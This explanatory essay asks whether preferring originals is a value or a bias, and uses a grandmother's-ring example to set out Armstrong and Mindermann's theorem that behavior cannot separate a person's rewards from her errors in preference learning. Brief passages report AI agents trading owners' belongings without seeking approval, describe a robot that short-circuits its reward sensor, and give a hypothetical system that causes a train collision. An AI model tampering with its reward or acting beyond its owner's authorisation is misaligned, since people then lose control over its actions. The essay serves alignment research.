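# Why behavior alone cannot show whether preferring originals is a bias or a value

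## The preference for originals and two ways to read it

Many people prefer an original object to a copy, even when the two are physically identical. This preference is easy to demonstrate, but it is hard to tell whether it is a value or a bias. People may care about where an object has been, or they may be mistaken about what it is.

The preference for originals is clearest when people imagine a machine that makes exact copies. In *Individualism and the Extended-Self*, Gjersoe, Newman and colleagues (2014) asked 241 adults in the United States and India to suppose that physicists had built one that could copy any object. Each person read about one object going into the machine, then saw a picture of two identical objects, one in each of the machine's two pods. The object was a painting by a famous artist, a sweater that had belonged to President John F. Kennedy, a moon rock or a dinosaur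 bone. The researchers gave the painting a market value of $1 million and the other three objects $10,000 each. Participants priced the original and the duplicate, and said how much they would like to own each and whether it belonged in a museum. The score for each was the average of these three answers on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Object | US, original | US, copy | India, original | India, copy |
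|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy's sweater | 78.5 | 28.6 | 59.9 | 49.1 |
| Painting | 75.8 | 38.5 | 69.9 | 57.0 |
| Dinosaur bone | 83.6 | 43.9 | 73.0 | 45.0 |
| Moon rock | 79.8 | 49.0 | 76.0 | 44.0 |

American respondents rated every copy below its original, with the largest gap, 50 points, for the sweater. Indian respondents rated the copy of the sweater only 11 points lower, a gap that chance could produce with about thirty people rating each object in each country. Their gap for the painting was reliable but about a third the size of the American one. The two countries did not reliably differ on the moon rock or the dinosaur bone. The Indian respondents therefore cared less than the Americans about originality in objects associated with a particular person, but had no general fondness for copies.

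Kennedy may mean little to people in India, so the researchers ran a follow-up with 609 new participants. They replaced him with each participant's favorite living celebrity, set every original at $10,000 and asked only about money. This time Indian respondents priced the original sweater above its copy. The gap was still smaller than the American one for both the sweater and the painting, and the countries again did not differ on the rock or the bone.

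Gjersoe and colleagues attribute the difference to individualism, on which the United States ranks near the top and India much lower. They relied on national rankings and did not measure individualism in their respondents, so the explanation is less certain than the difference itself. Their case against some rival explanations is stronger. For instance, a dollar buys more in India, but that should have shifted the prices of moon rocks too.

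The cultural difference doesn't show that the preference is a mere habit of thought, and therefore an error. Mistakes vary between countries, but so do tastes in food, which aren't mistakes.

The money question is also hard to interpret, because someone who prices the copied sweater low may only be predicting what collectors would pay, and may not care who wore it. Asking whether people want to own the object helps distinguish these motives, but the follow-up didn't include that question. An experiment with children avoids the problem, since few of them were thinking about resale. Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom, whose work the University of Bristol described in *Why children love their security blankets* (2007), showed children aged three to six a "copying machine" that was actually a conjurer's cabinet with an accomplice behind it. A quarter of the children refused to let the machine copy the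 toy they slept with. Most of the others wanted the original back.

### What the machine cannot copy

A *perfect duplicate* is a copy with all the physical properties of the original but a different history. An object's history, or *provenance*, is where it came from, who made it and who owned or touched it. The machine reproduces every thread and stain of Kennedy's sweater, but Kennedy never wore the copy.

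Psychologists often explain why people care about provenance by *psychological essentialism*, the tendency to treat things as having a hidden inner nature. The term normally applies to categories. For example, people tend to suppose that something inside every tiger makes it a tiger, though they usually have no idea what it is. Susan Gelman, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, extended the idea to single objects in 2013. An object's history isn't visible, but it makes the *Mona Lisa* authentic and can make a tattered blanket precious to the person who had it as a child.

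The extension is loose. Gelman and Echelbarger (2019) point out in *Children, Object Value, and Persuasion* that a tiger has its supposed essence from birth and shares it with all other tigers, while an object acquires a history that is unique to it. Still, both the essence and the history are hidden and hard to remove, and people believe both can cause things. An individual object's hidden nature may therefore come from its history or from contact with a person.

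In *Childhood Essentialism*, Gelman calls essentialism "a cognitive bias," but the examples there are false beliefs about categories. Most Americans, for instance, agree that two people of the same race will always be more alike genetically than two people of different races. By contrast, a person who prizes Kennedy's sweater because Kennedy wore it has the facts right. Hood and Bloom, in *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates* (2008), also used "bias" for the children's preference for the Queen's belongings over identical copies, but there the word may mean only a consistent lean in one direction. From here on, "bias" means an error that makes people do worse by their own standards.

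### Ana's ring

In a simpler case, without museums or collectors, Ana owns her grandmother's ring, and a machine has made a perfect copy of it. A jeweler would pay the same for either. Ana will swap the ring for the copy if she also gets more than 60 units of cash, but not for 60 or less.

On the *value reading*, Ana wants the ring her grandmother wore. Having it rather than the copy is worth 60 units to her, so she comes out 20 units ahead when she turns down the copy plus 40 units.

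On the *bias reading*, the copy would give Ana everything she wants from a ring, so the two rings are worth the same to her. Something in the way she decides makes her treat the original as if it were worth 60 units more. When she turns down the copy plus 40 units, she ends up 40 units worse off.

People sincerely hold both readings. *Technological Superstition*, an essay the technology writer Kevin Kelly published on his site The Technium as the tenth anniversary of the September 11 attacks approached, argues that the preference is a bias. Kelly grants that nearly everyone would keep their father's watch or their mother's necklace, and would feel cheated if someone swapped it for an identical one from the same production line. He thinks they feel this way because they believe the watch must contain something of their father that another watch would lack. "Of course, there is no difference,"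 he writes, and he calls the feeling magical thinking.

A reply in The New Atlantis, discussing the same watch and necklace, argues that one watch belonged to our father and the other did not, and that these are "hard, empirical facts" with nothing supernatural about them. The reply also objects that Kelly's objects are not identical, since Hemingway's typewriter, one of his main examples, presumably has bits of Hemingway's skin and hair lodged in it. This second objection is fair against Kelly, but it doesn't help Ana, because her machine would have copied the skin and hair as well. The first argument does apply to her case.

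Both writers expect the son to refuse the swap, but they disagree about why. Kelly thinks the son believes something false, while according to the reply he refuses because he cares about something true.

### From what people do to what they want

A *preference learner* is a system that infers what a person wants from data about that person. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published example. The system used Google Maps data on 110 million trips to estimate how travelers trade off distance against traffic, hills, safety and scenery. It could then recommend routes for journeys that were not in the data.

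The technique, *inverse reinforcement learning*, infers a reward function from observed behavior. A *reward function* gives each outcome a number, which is higher the more a person wants that outcome. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the other direction, starting with a reward function and searching for behavior that earns a high total.

To infer what people want from what they do, the learner needs some assumption about how wants lead to actions. The usual assumption is that people choose well, apart from random mistakes. If a driver takes the long road by the lake every morning, a learner with this assumption will conclude that she likes the lake. That may be true, but she may also not know about the shorter route through the tunnel. In that case, the learner will keep sending her past a lake she doesn't care about.

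*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) distinguishes what a person wants from how she chooses. A person's *policy* is the full rule for what she would do in every situation, observed or not. Ana's policy for the ring is to swap when the cash on top exceeds 60 and otherwise to keep what she has. The *planner* is the process that turns a reward function into a policy, and Armstrong and Mindermann write that it holds "all the rationality, irrationality, and biases of the human." A flawless planner always picks the option with the highest reward, while a forgetful, impatient or superstitious one sometimes picks another.

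A *decomposition* is a planner and a reward function that together produce the observed policy. The learner sees only the policy and must infer the pair, like someone who knows that two numbers add up to ten and wants to find the first.

Ana's two readings are two decompositions:

- **Value reading.** The reward function gives 60 to the ring and 0 to the copy, and counts cash at face value. The planner simply picks the higher total.
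- **Bias reading.** The reward function gives 0 to both rings and again counts cash at face value. The planner adds 60 to the grandmother's ring before it compares the options, and this is its error.

Suppose Ana is offered the copy and 40 units in exchange for the ring. In the first decomposition, she compares 60 with 40 and keeps the ring. In the second, the true comparison is 0 with 40, but the planner's error makes it 60 with 40, so she again keeps the ring. If the offer rises to 70 units, she swaps in both. The decompositions differ only in whether they place the 60 in the reward function or the planner, and no offer of cash for the swap will reveal which is right. Armstrong and Mindermann proved the general result that behavior never determines the division between what a person wants and how she errs.

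### Why it matters which reading a learner adopts

A learner that only predicts Ana's choices can adopt either reading and always be right. But the two readings can lead to different choices when the learner acts for her. Suppose Ana hands her affairs to an automated assistant, and someone offers it the copy and 40 units for the ring. An assistant built on the value reading declines, as Ana would. An assistant built on the bias reading accepts, because it treats her preference for the original as a mistake. It counts the rings as equal and concludes that the swap leaves her 40 units better off. The two assistants disagree in this way about every offer above 0 and up to 60 units. Above 60, both swap, and if Ana would have to pay to swap, both refuse.

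Wrongly trading the ring away is harder to undo than wrongly keeping it. If the bias reading is correct and the assistant protects the ring, Ana misses out on at most 60 units of cash, and she can usually take a later offer. If the value reading is correct and the assistant trades the ring away, it may be gone for good. Ana might not even notice, since she can't tell the replacement from the original, but she would still be worse off because she wanted her grandmother's ring and no longer has it. The learner therefore couldn't use her failure to complain as evidence of whether it had chosen correctly.

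Assistants of roughly this kind already exist. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded the real belongings of 69 of the company's employees. They made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, without going back to the owners for approval. One agent bought its user the exact same snowboard he already owned. Heirlooms were fairly safe because the agents learned what to sell by briefly interviewing each owner, not by watching how they lived.

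Other agents work from records of behavior. In *iPrefBench*, Ning, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven AI agents an invented phone user's activity log, which had 3,051 events, and 130 requests that left out details such as which restaurant or what time. The agents could look for the missing details in the log or ask a simulated version of the user. The best agent carried out 91.6% of the required actions but got only 47.7% of the tasks entirely right. It asked for fewer than half of the details that only the user could supply, and often guessed.

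In 13 of the tasks, the option the user normally prefers is unavailable, and the agent has to find out whether a substitute will do. This is close to the question about Ana's ring, but Ning and colleagues wrote the invented user's preferences themselves, so they could mark each agent's choice right or wrong. No one specified Ana's preferences in advance, and a log of every swap she ever accepted or refused would look the same whether her preference for the original is a bias or a value.

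## How one policy fits every account of what a person wants

Ana's choices fit many more readings than these two. For any reward function, even one on which she hates both the ring and money, some planner turns it into exactly the choices she makes. Armstrong and Mindermann prove this in a couple of lines.

### A world without rewards

Their model begins with a world without rewards, made up of a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state after each action. In Ana's world, each state is an offer of the copy plus *c* units of cash for the ring, where *c* is a whole number from 0 to 160. She can keep the ring or swap it, and either choice is final.

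A reward function *R* gives every action in every state a number from −1 to 1, and a policy names one action for every state. Ana's policy, *π*, is still to swap only when *c* is more than 60. A planner *p* is a function from reward functions to policies, so *p*(*R*) is what someone with planner *p* would do if *R* were what she wanted. The pair (*p*, *R*) is *compatible* with Ana's policy if *p*(*R*) = *π*, and every compatible pair is a decomposition of that policy.

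A planner assigns a policy to every reward function, including those Ana doesn't have, so it also describes what she would do if she wanted other things. Nobody can check what she would do in those cases by watching her, because in the model her one reward function never changes, and this causes most of the difficulty.

Naming a single action for each state only slightly restricts the human behavior the model can describe, because a state can contain the person's whole history. The model therefore also covers people who choose differently on Tuesday because of what happened on Monday.

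### Four decompositions of Ana's choices

So far we have treated the copy as worth nothing, because only the 60-unit gap between the rings mattered. Suppose now that the copy is worth 40 units to Ana. On the value reading, the original is worth 100, and her planner picks the option with the higher reward without error. On the bias reading, both rings are worth 40, and her planner adds 60 to whatever is labeled original before comparing the options.

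Two other decompositions are much less natural. In one, Ana wants nothing. Every outcome has a reward of zero, and her planner produces her actual policy whatever reward function it receives. In the other, every reward from the value reading has its sign reversed, so Ana dislikes both her grandmother's ring and cash, and her planner picks the option with the lowest reward.

The table gives the reward that each decomposition assigns to keeping the ring and to three possible swaps.

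| Decomposition | Keep ring | Copy + 40 | Copy + 60 | Copy + 70 | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value reading | 100 | 80 | 100 | 110 | Picks the higher reward |
| Bias reading | 40 | 80 | 100 | 110 | Adds 60 to the original, then picks the higher total |
| Zero reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Follows Ana's policy regardless |
| Sign-reversed | −100 | −80 | −100 | −110 | Picks the lower reward |

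Under all four accounts, Ana keeps the ring at 40 and 60 (ties go to keeping) and swaps at 70, and her choices also match at every other offer. On the value reading, she swaps when 40 + *c* is more than 100, so when *c* is more than 60. On the bias reading, she compares 40 + *c* with 40 + 60, which gives the same threshold. On the sign-reversed reading, she swaps when −(40 + *c*) is lower than −100, which again means *c* is more than 60. The zero-reward planner has the same threshold built in.

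These rewards are too large for the model, which allows none beyond 1. Dividing them all by 200 brings them within that limit without changing any choice. The ring's reward becomes 0.5, the copy's becomes 0.2, and the planner's error shrinks to 0.3.

The four readings differ on which of Ana's choices were good for her. When she refuses the copy plus 40 units, she gains on the value reading, loses on the bias and sign-reversed readings, and neither gains nor loses on the zero-reward reading. When she accepts 70 units, she gains on the value and bias readings but loses on the sign-reversed one.

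### Why there is always another decomposition

Theorem 1 of Armstrong and Mindermann has two parts. First, for every policy *π* and every reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* with *p*(*R*) = *π*. This is true because one possible planner maps every reward function to *π*. Second, for any planner that can produce *π*, some reward function makes it do so, which is true by definition.

Ana's behavior therefore doesn't narrow down her reward function at all, and barely narrows down her planner. She might want to own as few rings as possible, or want the copy at any price, and either would fit every choice she will ever make.

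Even if we ban planners that ignore their input, any reward function can still be made to fit Ana's policy. For any reward function *R*, let *D* be the value reading's rewards minus *R*. A planner can add *D* to whatever rewards it receives and then pick the highest total. This planner responds to what Ana wants, since different rewards can lead it to different choices. But when it receives *R*, the sum is the value reading's rewards, so it produces Ana's policy. The bias reading is one example, with a *D* of 60 for keeping the ring and 0 for swapping it. With a different *D*, the same method could classify any other preference as an error.

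The same paper gives three decompositions that anyone can build from a policy without knowing anything else about the person. Its Lemma 6 is that all three are compatible with the policy. They are:

- The zero reward function, with the planner that always produces *π*. This is the third row of Ana's table.
- A reward function *R*<sub>*π*</sub> that gives 1 to whatever action *π* names and 0 to every other action, with a "greedy" planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The action with the highest reward is always the one *π* names, so the planner produces *π*.
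- The negative of that reward function, with an "anti-greedy" planner that picks the action with the lowest reward. The two minus signs cancel, and the planner again produces *π*.

On the second account, Ana wants to do exactly what she does. At an offer of 60, her reward is 1 for keeping the ring, and at 61 it is 1 for letting it go. She never makes a mistake on this account, or on the first, where all outcomes are equally good to her. On the third, she gets the worst available result at every step.

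Economists know a version of the second decomposition. Rawat and Rust point out that when a person's choices are partly random, one can always set the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. These rewards fit the behavior perfectly but can be far from the true ones, so a perfect fit is no evidence that a learner has found what the person wants.

Reversing both the rewards and the planner's response to them leaves the policy unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel. This works for any decomposition, not only trivial ones. For every account on which Ana sensibly pursues what she wants, there is another on which she wants the opposite and acts against her own wants. The account on which her preference for originals is a bias also has a reversed version that fits the same behavior.

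### What the learner already has

Collecting more evidence of Ana's behavior would not help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume from the start that the learner knows the policy and the world perfectly, so it can already predict everything she will do. It would learn nothing new from a longer log of her swaps or from a new kind of offer, because her response to that offer is already part of her policy.

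Speech is also behavior, so if the model includes states in which someone asks Ana why she kept the ring, her policy includes her answer. On the value reading, she is reporting what she wants when she says "because it was my grandmother's." On the bias reading, the same habit that makes her overvalue the ring also makes her give that answer. Kevin Kelly, who thinks attachments like hers are magical thinking, would expect her to say it too. A learner may have good reasons to trust what Ana says about herself, but it can't get those reasons from the recording.

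Armstrong gives a smaller example in a post on the forum LessWrong. An agent presses one button repeatedly until an outsider presses a switch, and from then on it presses a second button. The agent may like the first button, in which case the switch works like coercive brain surgery. It may have liked the second button all along, in which case the switch frees it from a tiresome social obligation. Or the switch may change what the agent likes. The agent's entire program can be written in two sentences, and knowing it gives no reason to prefer any of these accounts over the others.

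A more recent paper, *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026), considers two possible worlds that would produce the same archive of a person's past but in which different actions are best for her. In Ana's case, the worlds are the two readings, and the decision is whether to accept the copy plus 40 units. Any procedure that uses only the archive must behave the same way in both worlds. Its chances of being right in each world therefore add up to at most 1, so in at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time. More data of the same kind does not change this.

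The paper lists ways around the problem, including interventions and "direct, reliable preference declarations". These help with an archive, which may lack the crucial test. But they don't get around Theorem 1, because the learner there already has any behavior that an intervention could add. Declarations help if they are reliable, but calling them reliable assumes something about Ana's planner.

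### Two milder ambiguities

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have known since the field began that behavior leaves rewards uncertain. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sort the known problems into two kinds, both less serious than Ana's.

Amin and Singh call one kind of ambiguity representational. Multiplying all of a person's rewards by a positive number, or adding the same number to each, never changes which option is best. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 therefore describe the same wants as 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. Dividing Ana's numbers by 200 was a change of this kind, like counting money in cents instead of dollars. They also put the constant reward function in this category, because someone who is indifferent to everything may behave in any way.

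The other kind is experimental, meaning that the learner has seen too few situations. If Ana has turned down offers of 10 and 20 units and received no others, her threshold could lie anywhere from 20 upward. More offers would narrow the range, and if each one halves what remains, eight are enough to find her threshold among all 161 possibilities. Amin and Singh prove a similar general result, that a learner that can freely choose how actions lead to outcomes needs only a few experiments to recover the rewards, up to the harmless changes of scale. According to Rawat and Rust, Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that two sufficiently different environments are enough to determine the rewards up to a constant.

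These remedies all assume that the person chooses well, apart from random errors. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a third kind of ambiguity, which appears when the person may err in other ways. The value and bias readings show that it differs from the first two. No change of scale turns rewards of 100 and 40 for the two rings into 40 and 40, and no additional offer can separate the readings, because both predict the same choice for every offer.

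Even a fairly strong assumption about competence may tell us less about a person's preferences than we would like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies someone who is still learning to act well, and whose average loss compared with the best policy shrinks toward zero over time. In general, her behavior reveals only her favorite action in each state, not how she ranks the others. The same assumption would rule out the bias reading of Ana, because on that reading she keeps losing 40 units every time she refuses the copy plus 40. But anyone who accepts the bias reading will reject the assumption that her losses shrink.

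A learner with a fixed theory of how people err faces a different problem, because the theory may be wrong. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) separately examine how much uncertainty remains if the theory is right and how inaccurate the inferred rewards can be if it is wrong. They think no realistic theory of human choice will ever be entirely correct. So a designer can fix the theory in advance and risk getting it wrong, or leave it open and learn nothing about rewards.

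### How much a learner can lose

A system that acts on the wrong reward function may earn less reward than the best possible policy would, and this loss is called *regret*. Armstrong and Mindermann ask how large regret could be if the reward function could be anything. They take their answer from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which is about robots with faulty sensors. In one of its examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum. The robot sees the reading but not the true reward, and has to work out which readings to trust.

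Suppose the sensor could have any fault. Then every world the robot might be in has a mirror world, where a true reward of *r* becomes 1 − *r* (0.9 becomes 0.1) and a different fault makes the sensor show the same readings. The robot can't tell the two worlds apart, so it does the same thing in both. If it earns a total of *G* over *t* steps in the first world, it earns *t* − *G* in the mirror world.

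Let the best possible total in the first world be *M* and the worst *m*. The robot's regret there is *M* − *G*. In the mirror world the best possible total is *t* − *m*, so its regret is (*t* − *m*) − (*t* − *G*), which is *G* − *m*. The two regrets add up to *M* − *m*, the largest possible regret in the first world, so at least one of them is half of that or more. If the first world is the one where the possible regret is largest, then whatever the robot does, its worst-case regret is at least half of the maximum.

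With Ana, the planner takes the place of the fault. Her policy is a distorted signal of her rewards, and the same argument applies if any distortion is possible. Suppose an assistant must decide once whether to keep the ring or swap it. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, so it loses at most 2, when it chooses an option worth −1 over one worth 1. If it keeps the ring, it loses 2 under one reward function, and if it swaps, it loses 2 under the reversed one. Tossing a coin lowers the expected loss to 1, half the maximum, in both cases, and no strategy can guarantee a lower expected loss. By Theorem 1, both reward functions fit everything Ana does.

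A NeurIPS reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper thought that carrying this result over couldn't have taken much work, and urged them to emphasize their finding about simplicity more. The reviewer seems right about the novelty. The bound also describes the worst case over all reward functions, including ones that nobody would take seriously, so it doesn't imply that a sensible learner will probably lose half of everything. Everitt and colleagues themselves call the result unsurprising, since allowing every fault leaves effectively no connection between what the robot sees and what is true. Their positive results all start by limiting the faults, for instance by assuming that the sensor works properly in the lab.

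Still, a learner can do a lot of damage even if its theory of what someone wants isn't wild. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) gives the example of a system that controls two switches at a railroad junction. Its values match the human ones for three of the four settings. For the fourth, in which the trains collide, the human value is 0 and the system's is 1. A system that pursues its values hard enough will choose the collision. The paper proves that whenever people rate no state of a finite world as perfect, a single wrong value can be enough to cause the worst outcome. It does not show that such an error is likely.

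### Is and ought

David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that no set of facts about how things are implies how they ought to be, unless one adds a premise that already contains an "ought". Armstrong and Mindermann present their result as an instance of this. The "is" is Ana's behavior, the "ought" is her reward function, and the missing premise is an assumption about her planner. They call such premises *normative assumptions*. These favor one decomposition over another that produces the same policy, so they can't be inferred from behavior.

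Suppose a learner considers only the reward functions of the value and bias readings, and initially assigns them equal probability. It also considers two planners, the error-free one with probability *q* and the one that adds 60 to originals with probability 1 − *q*. Ana's behavior rules out two of the four combinations. An error-free Ana who valued the rings equally would swap for a single unit of cash, and an Ana who valued the ring at 100 and also added 60 to it would hold out for more than 120. That leaves the value and bias readings, with odds of *q* to 1 − *q*. The learner's final confidence that Ana values the ring therefore equals its initial confidence that she doesn't make this kind of error, whether that was 90% or 20%.

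So the learner can infer from Ana's behavior which wants go with which errors, but not the starting value of *q*. The LessWrong post *reward learning summary* points out that the dependence also runs the other way, since the learner can't find out how Ana errs without assumptions about what she wants.

Spizzirri (2026) takes the comparison with Hume further in *The Specification Trap*. A person who picks one option over another may be acting on a deep commitment or a passing whim, or may have misunderstood the question, and the recorded choice is the same in each case. Spizzirri argues that assuming people have a utility function and estimating it from the data only moves the gap, because the assumption is itself a normative commitment.

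The comparison to Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" fits some parts of the problem better than others. What Ana wants may be an ordinary fact about her psychology. If so, going from her behavior to her wants means inferring one fact from another, and the difficulty is that several theories can fit the same data. Hume's gap arises when someone calls part of her planner an error, as the bias reading does, because an error is a departure from how she ought to choose. It arises again when a designer concludes that an assistant should give her what she wants, a step that any assistant acting for her depends on.

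### What the theorem leaves open

Armstrong's post begins "Humans have no values" and adds the qualification about strong assumptions in the next sentence. Without that qualification, the claim is much stronger than the theorem supports. There may be a fact about what Ana values even though her behavior doesn't determine her reward function. Similarly, someone who knows only that two numbers add up to ten can't name the first, even though it may have a definite value. One reader of the post suspected that there is no such fact about people, because if a person was never assembled from a planner and a reward function, no decomposition is true, though some are useful. That may be correct, but it is a separate claim about how minds work, and Theorem 1 is no evidence for it.

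Every compatible pair still predicts Ana's choices perfectly, however absurd its account of her. Skalse and Abate point out that a system meant only to imitate someone doesn't need her true preferences, as long as the inferred ones help it imitate her.

Some decompositions are also less believable than others. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) uses the sign-reversed reading as its example of a hypothesis that fits the behavior but is plainly implausible. The reader who doubted that any decomposition is true also thought the result much less worrying than it sounds. That morning he had picked up a knife and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself. He argued that a learner could surely conclude that he wanted the sandwich, and that a few more natural assumptions like that one would let it start learning what people want. Armstrong replied that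 he was trying to make inverse reinforcement learning work, not abandon it. He said that any particular reward function is easy to rule out, but a great many remain, and nobody had spelled out the natural assumptions in enough detail to reach the right one.

Ana's case supports his view. The sandwich principle, that people don't generally do what they want least, rules out the sign-reversed reading. The equally modest assumption that she wants something rules out the zero-reward reading. But neither assumption rules out the value reading or the bias reading, the two that people actually disagree about, because on both of them Ana wants sensible things and mostly gets them.

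## Why choosing the simplest explanation does not settle it

When many theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simple ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a learner that prefers simple decompositions would not discard the one on which Ana hates her grandmother's ring and always picks what she hates. They make this argument in the paper discussed above and in another version of it, *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (2018).

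### How simplicity helps with prediction

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give the example of a string of a million ones, which "one million ones" describes completely. A record of a million coin tosses would probably need about a million bits, because it has no pattern that would shorten the description. A *simplicity prior* gives each hypothesis a starting probability based on its complexity. A hypothesis of complexity *K* gets a weight of 2<sup>−*K*</sup>, so each additional bit halves the weight.

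Suppose a learner has seen Ana's response to every offer except 130 units. She refused every offer up to 60 and accepted every higher offer the learner saw. If the learner began by treating all possible policies as equally likely, it cannot use these 160 responses to predict the last one. Two policies fit them, one in which she accepts 130 and one in which she refuses it, and they are still equally likely. Results of this kind are called no-free-lunch theorems. In one of them, every learner is right about exactly half of the unseen cases, averaged over all possible yes-or-no problems.

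A simplicity prior breaks the tie. "Swap above 60" has a shorter program than "swap above 60, except at 130", so the learner expects Ana to accept at 130. Lattimore and Hutter point out that without such a preference, a sky that has been blue for a thousand years would be as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. They prove that a simplicity prior does better than guessing, though they call the result "extremely weak".

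The prior also fits real data fairly well. At most one random string in 512 has a program ten or more bits shorter than the string itself, but *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) shows that real datasets compress easily. It also reports that networks designed for images could learn from tables of airline delays, and that even language models with random, untrained weights favor simple sequences.

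In these cases the competing hypotheses make different predictions about something the learner hasn't seen, so simplicity can help it work out Ana's policy from a partial record. But once it has the policy, the remaining decompositions predict the same response to every offer, and the learner can choose between them only by length.

### Short programs for absurd accounts

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Switching between two languages changes an object's complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the object, but someone could still design a language that gives a chosen decomposition a one-letter name. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider only *c-reasonable* languages, in which a few simple operations each add at most *c* bits. These operations are running a planner on a reward function to get a policy, turning a policy into one of the three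 trivial decompositions, and negating both the planner and the reward function. Each takes a line or two in ordinary programming languages.

Proposition 7 states that the trivial decompositions are among the simplest compatible with the policy. Let *K* be the complexity of Ana's policy, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Any decomposition can be turned into such a program by running its planner on its reward function, which adds at most *c* bits. No decomposition can therefore be shorter than *K* − *c*, because the resulting program would be shorter than *K*. A trivial decomposition is the policy in a wrapper, so its length is at most *K* + *c*. It is therefore at most 2*c* bits longer than the shortest decomposition.

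By Proposition 8, reversing the signs of any decomposition (*p*, *R*) to get (−*p*, −*R*) adds at most *c* bits to its length. Reversing the signs again restores the original, so (*p*, *R*) is also at most *c* bits longer than (−*p*, −*R*). Favoring short programs therefore barely distinguishes what Ana wants from the exact opposite.

Both results depend on *c* being small. If *c* were 20, a trivial decomposition could be 40 bits longer than the best one, and a simplicity prior would make it about a trillion times less likely. A NeurIPS reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper made a similar complaint and asked for an upper limit on the constant. The complaint matters less for Proposition 8, because "pick the highest" and "pick the lowest" are about equally long in most languages. A programmer can also reverse every sign without lengthening the program by recording penalties instead of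 rewards.

The trivial decompositions might be slow even if they are short. On the account where Ana wants to do exactly what she does, the greedy planner looks up the reward for each action, and each lookup runs her whole policy to check whether the action matches. This adds little time with two actions but a lot with a thousand. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider measures that add a program's running time, or the logarithm of that time, to its length.

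The zero-reward decomposition does just as well on these measures, because its planner runs the policy only once. To do as well, the greedy decomposition needs the extra assumption that planners can access the reward function's code. Its planner can then detect that the code merely checks actions against the policy, and run the policy once itself.

Other repairs are easier to rule out. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward function alone, doesn't help, because in every trivial decomposition one of the two has almost no complexity. Some people have suggested requiring the two to be about equally complex. That excludes all three trivial decompositions, but a learner could meet the requirement with an equally absurd account that uses the zero-reward account for offers of an even number of units and the greedy account for odd ones.

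### Is the sensible account longer?

None of this shows that a sensible decomposition is longer than an absurd one, though Armstrong and Mindermann believe it is. Their Conjecture 9, which they argue for but don't prove, is that the decomposition people would endorse is not close to the simplest.

The argument is based on how far each action falls short of the best one available, as measured by the decomposition's own reward function. This shortfall is always 0 on the zero-reward and greedy accounts, and always 1 on the reversed greedy account. On a realistic account of a person, it varies between situations because it reflects every bias, lapse of attention and sacrifice made for a later benefit. A realistic decomposition determines this long, irregular list of shortfalls as well as the person's behavior, so its program should be longer than one for the behavior alone.

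The *Impossibility* version of the paper states this as a theorem, but only by assuming that the list needs more than 5*c* additional bits even when the policy is known. The same reviewer thought this assumption lacked justification and the 5 looked contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann's reply then persuaded the reviewer that the list is probably complex.

In *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, Armstrong later argued more briefly that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than her full policy, so a learner must get the missing information from normative assumptions. He suggested that a learner with a good grasp of human concepts might need only a short instruction, such as to treat a collection of psychology research as roughly true. A learner following that instruction could misjudge Ana by taking psychologists' loose use of "bias" as a finding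 that she is in error.

### Kokotajlo's objection

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo accepted that the trivial decompositions are short but objected to the claim that the sensible one is longer. He thought the same reasoning would discredit Occam's razor in physics, where most people trust it.

Physicists also explain the history of the universe with two parts, its initial conditions and its laws. This pair has trivial versions too. In one, the universe begins as an empty void, and a single law lists everything that ever happens. In another, the initial conditions contain the entire history, and the laws do nothing. Both versions are nearly as short as the shortest description of the history. The real laws are complicated, and physicists haven't finished finding them. If facts like these show that Occam's razor fails for preferences, they should also show that it fails for physics.

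The choice matters in physics when someone asks what would have happened in other circumstances. Suppose we ask whether missiles would have been launched if someone had posted the nuclear launch codes online. On the empty-void account, we change the initial conditions and keep the law, but the law still lists the same events, so posting the codes would apparently have been harmless.

Kokotajlo then proposed the *Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis*, that the sensible decomposition is the shortest way to generate the policy. Perhaps the shortest program for everything Ana does starts with what she wants and then applies her errors. Every trivial decomposition would then contain this program, because it contains her policy, and would add a wrapper. The sensible decomposition would be slightly shorter than all of them, so a search for the simplest would find it first. This is consistent with Proposition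 7, which implies only that the trivial decompositions are close to the shortest.

He also denied that more information means more complexity. The phrase "twenty nines" is shorter than the digit 9 written twenty times, yet it also contains the spelling of "nines". The true laws and initial conditions can be used to work out what would have happened in other circumstances, which a bare record of events can't, and they may still be the shortest way to write that record down. A sensible decomposition of Ana's policy could likewise include information about her biases without being any longer than the policy itself.

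### Armstrong's answers

Armstrong agreed that the claim about sensible decompositions had much weaker formal support than the claim about trivial ones. He defended it by comparing two compressed files, one that unpacks into a picture and another that unpacks into the same picture plus a second, detailed one. The second file has to be larger unless the second picture can be worked out from the first. In this analogy, the first picture is the policy and the second is the list of biases.

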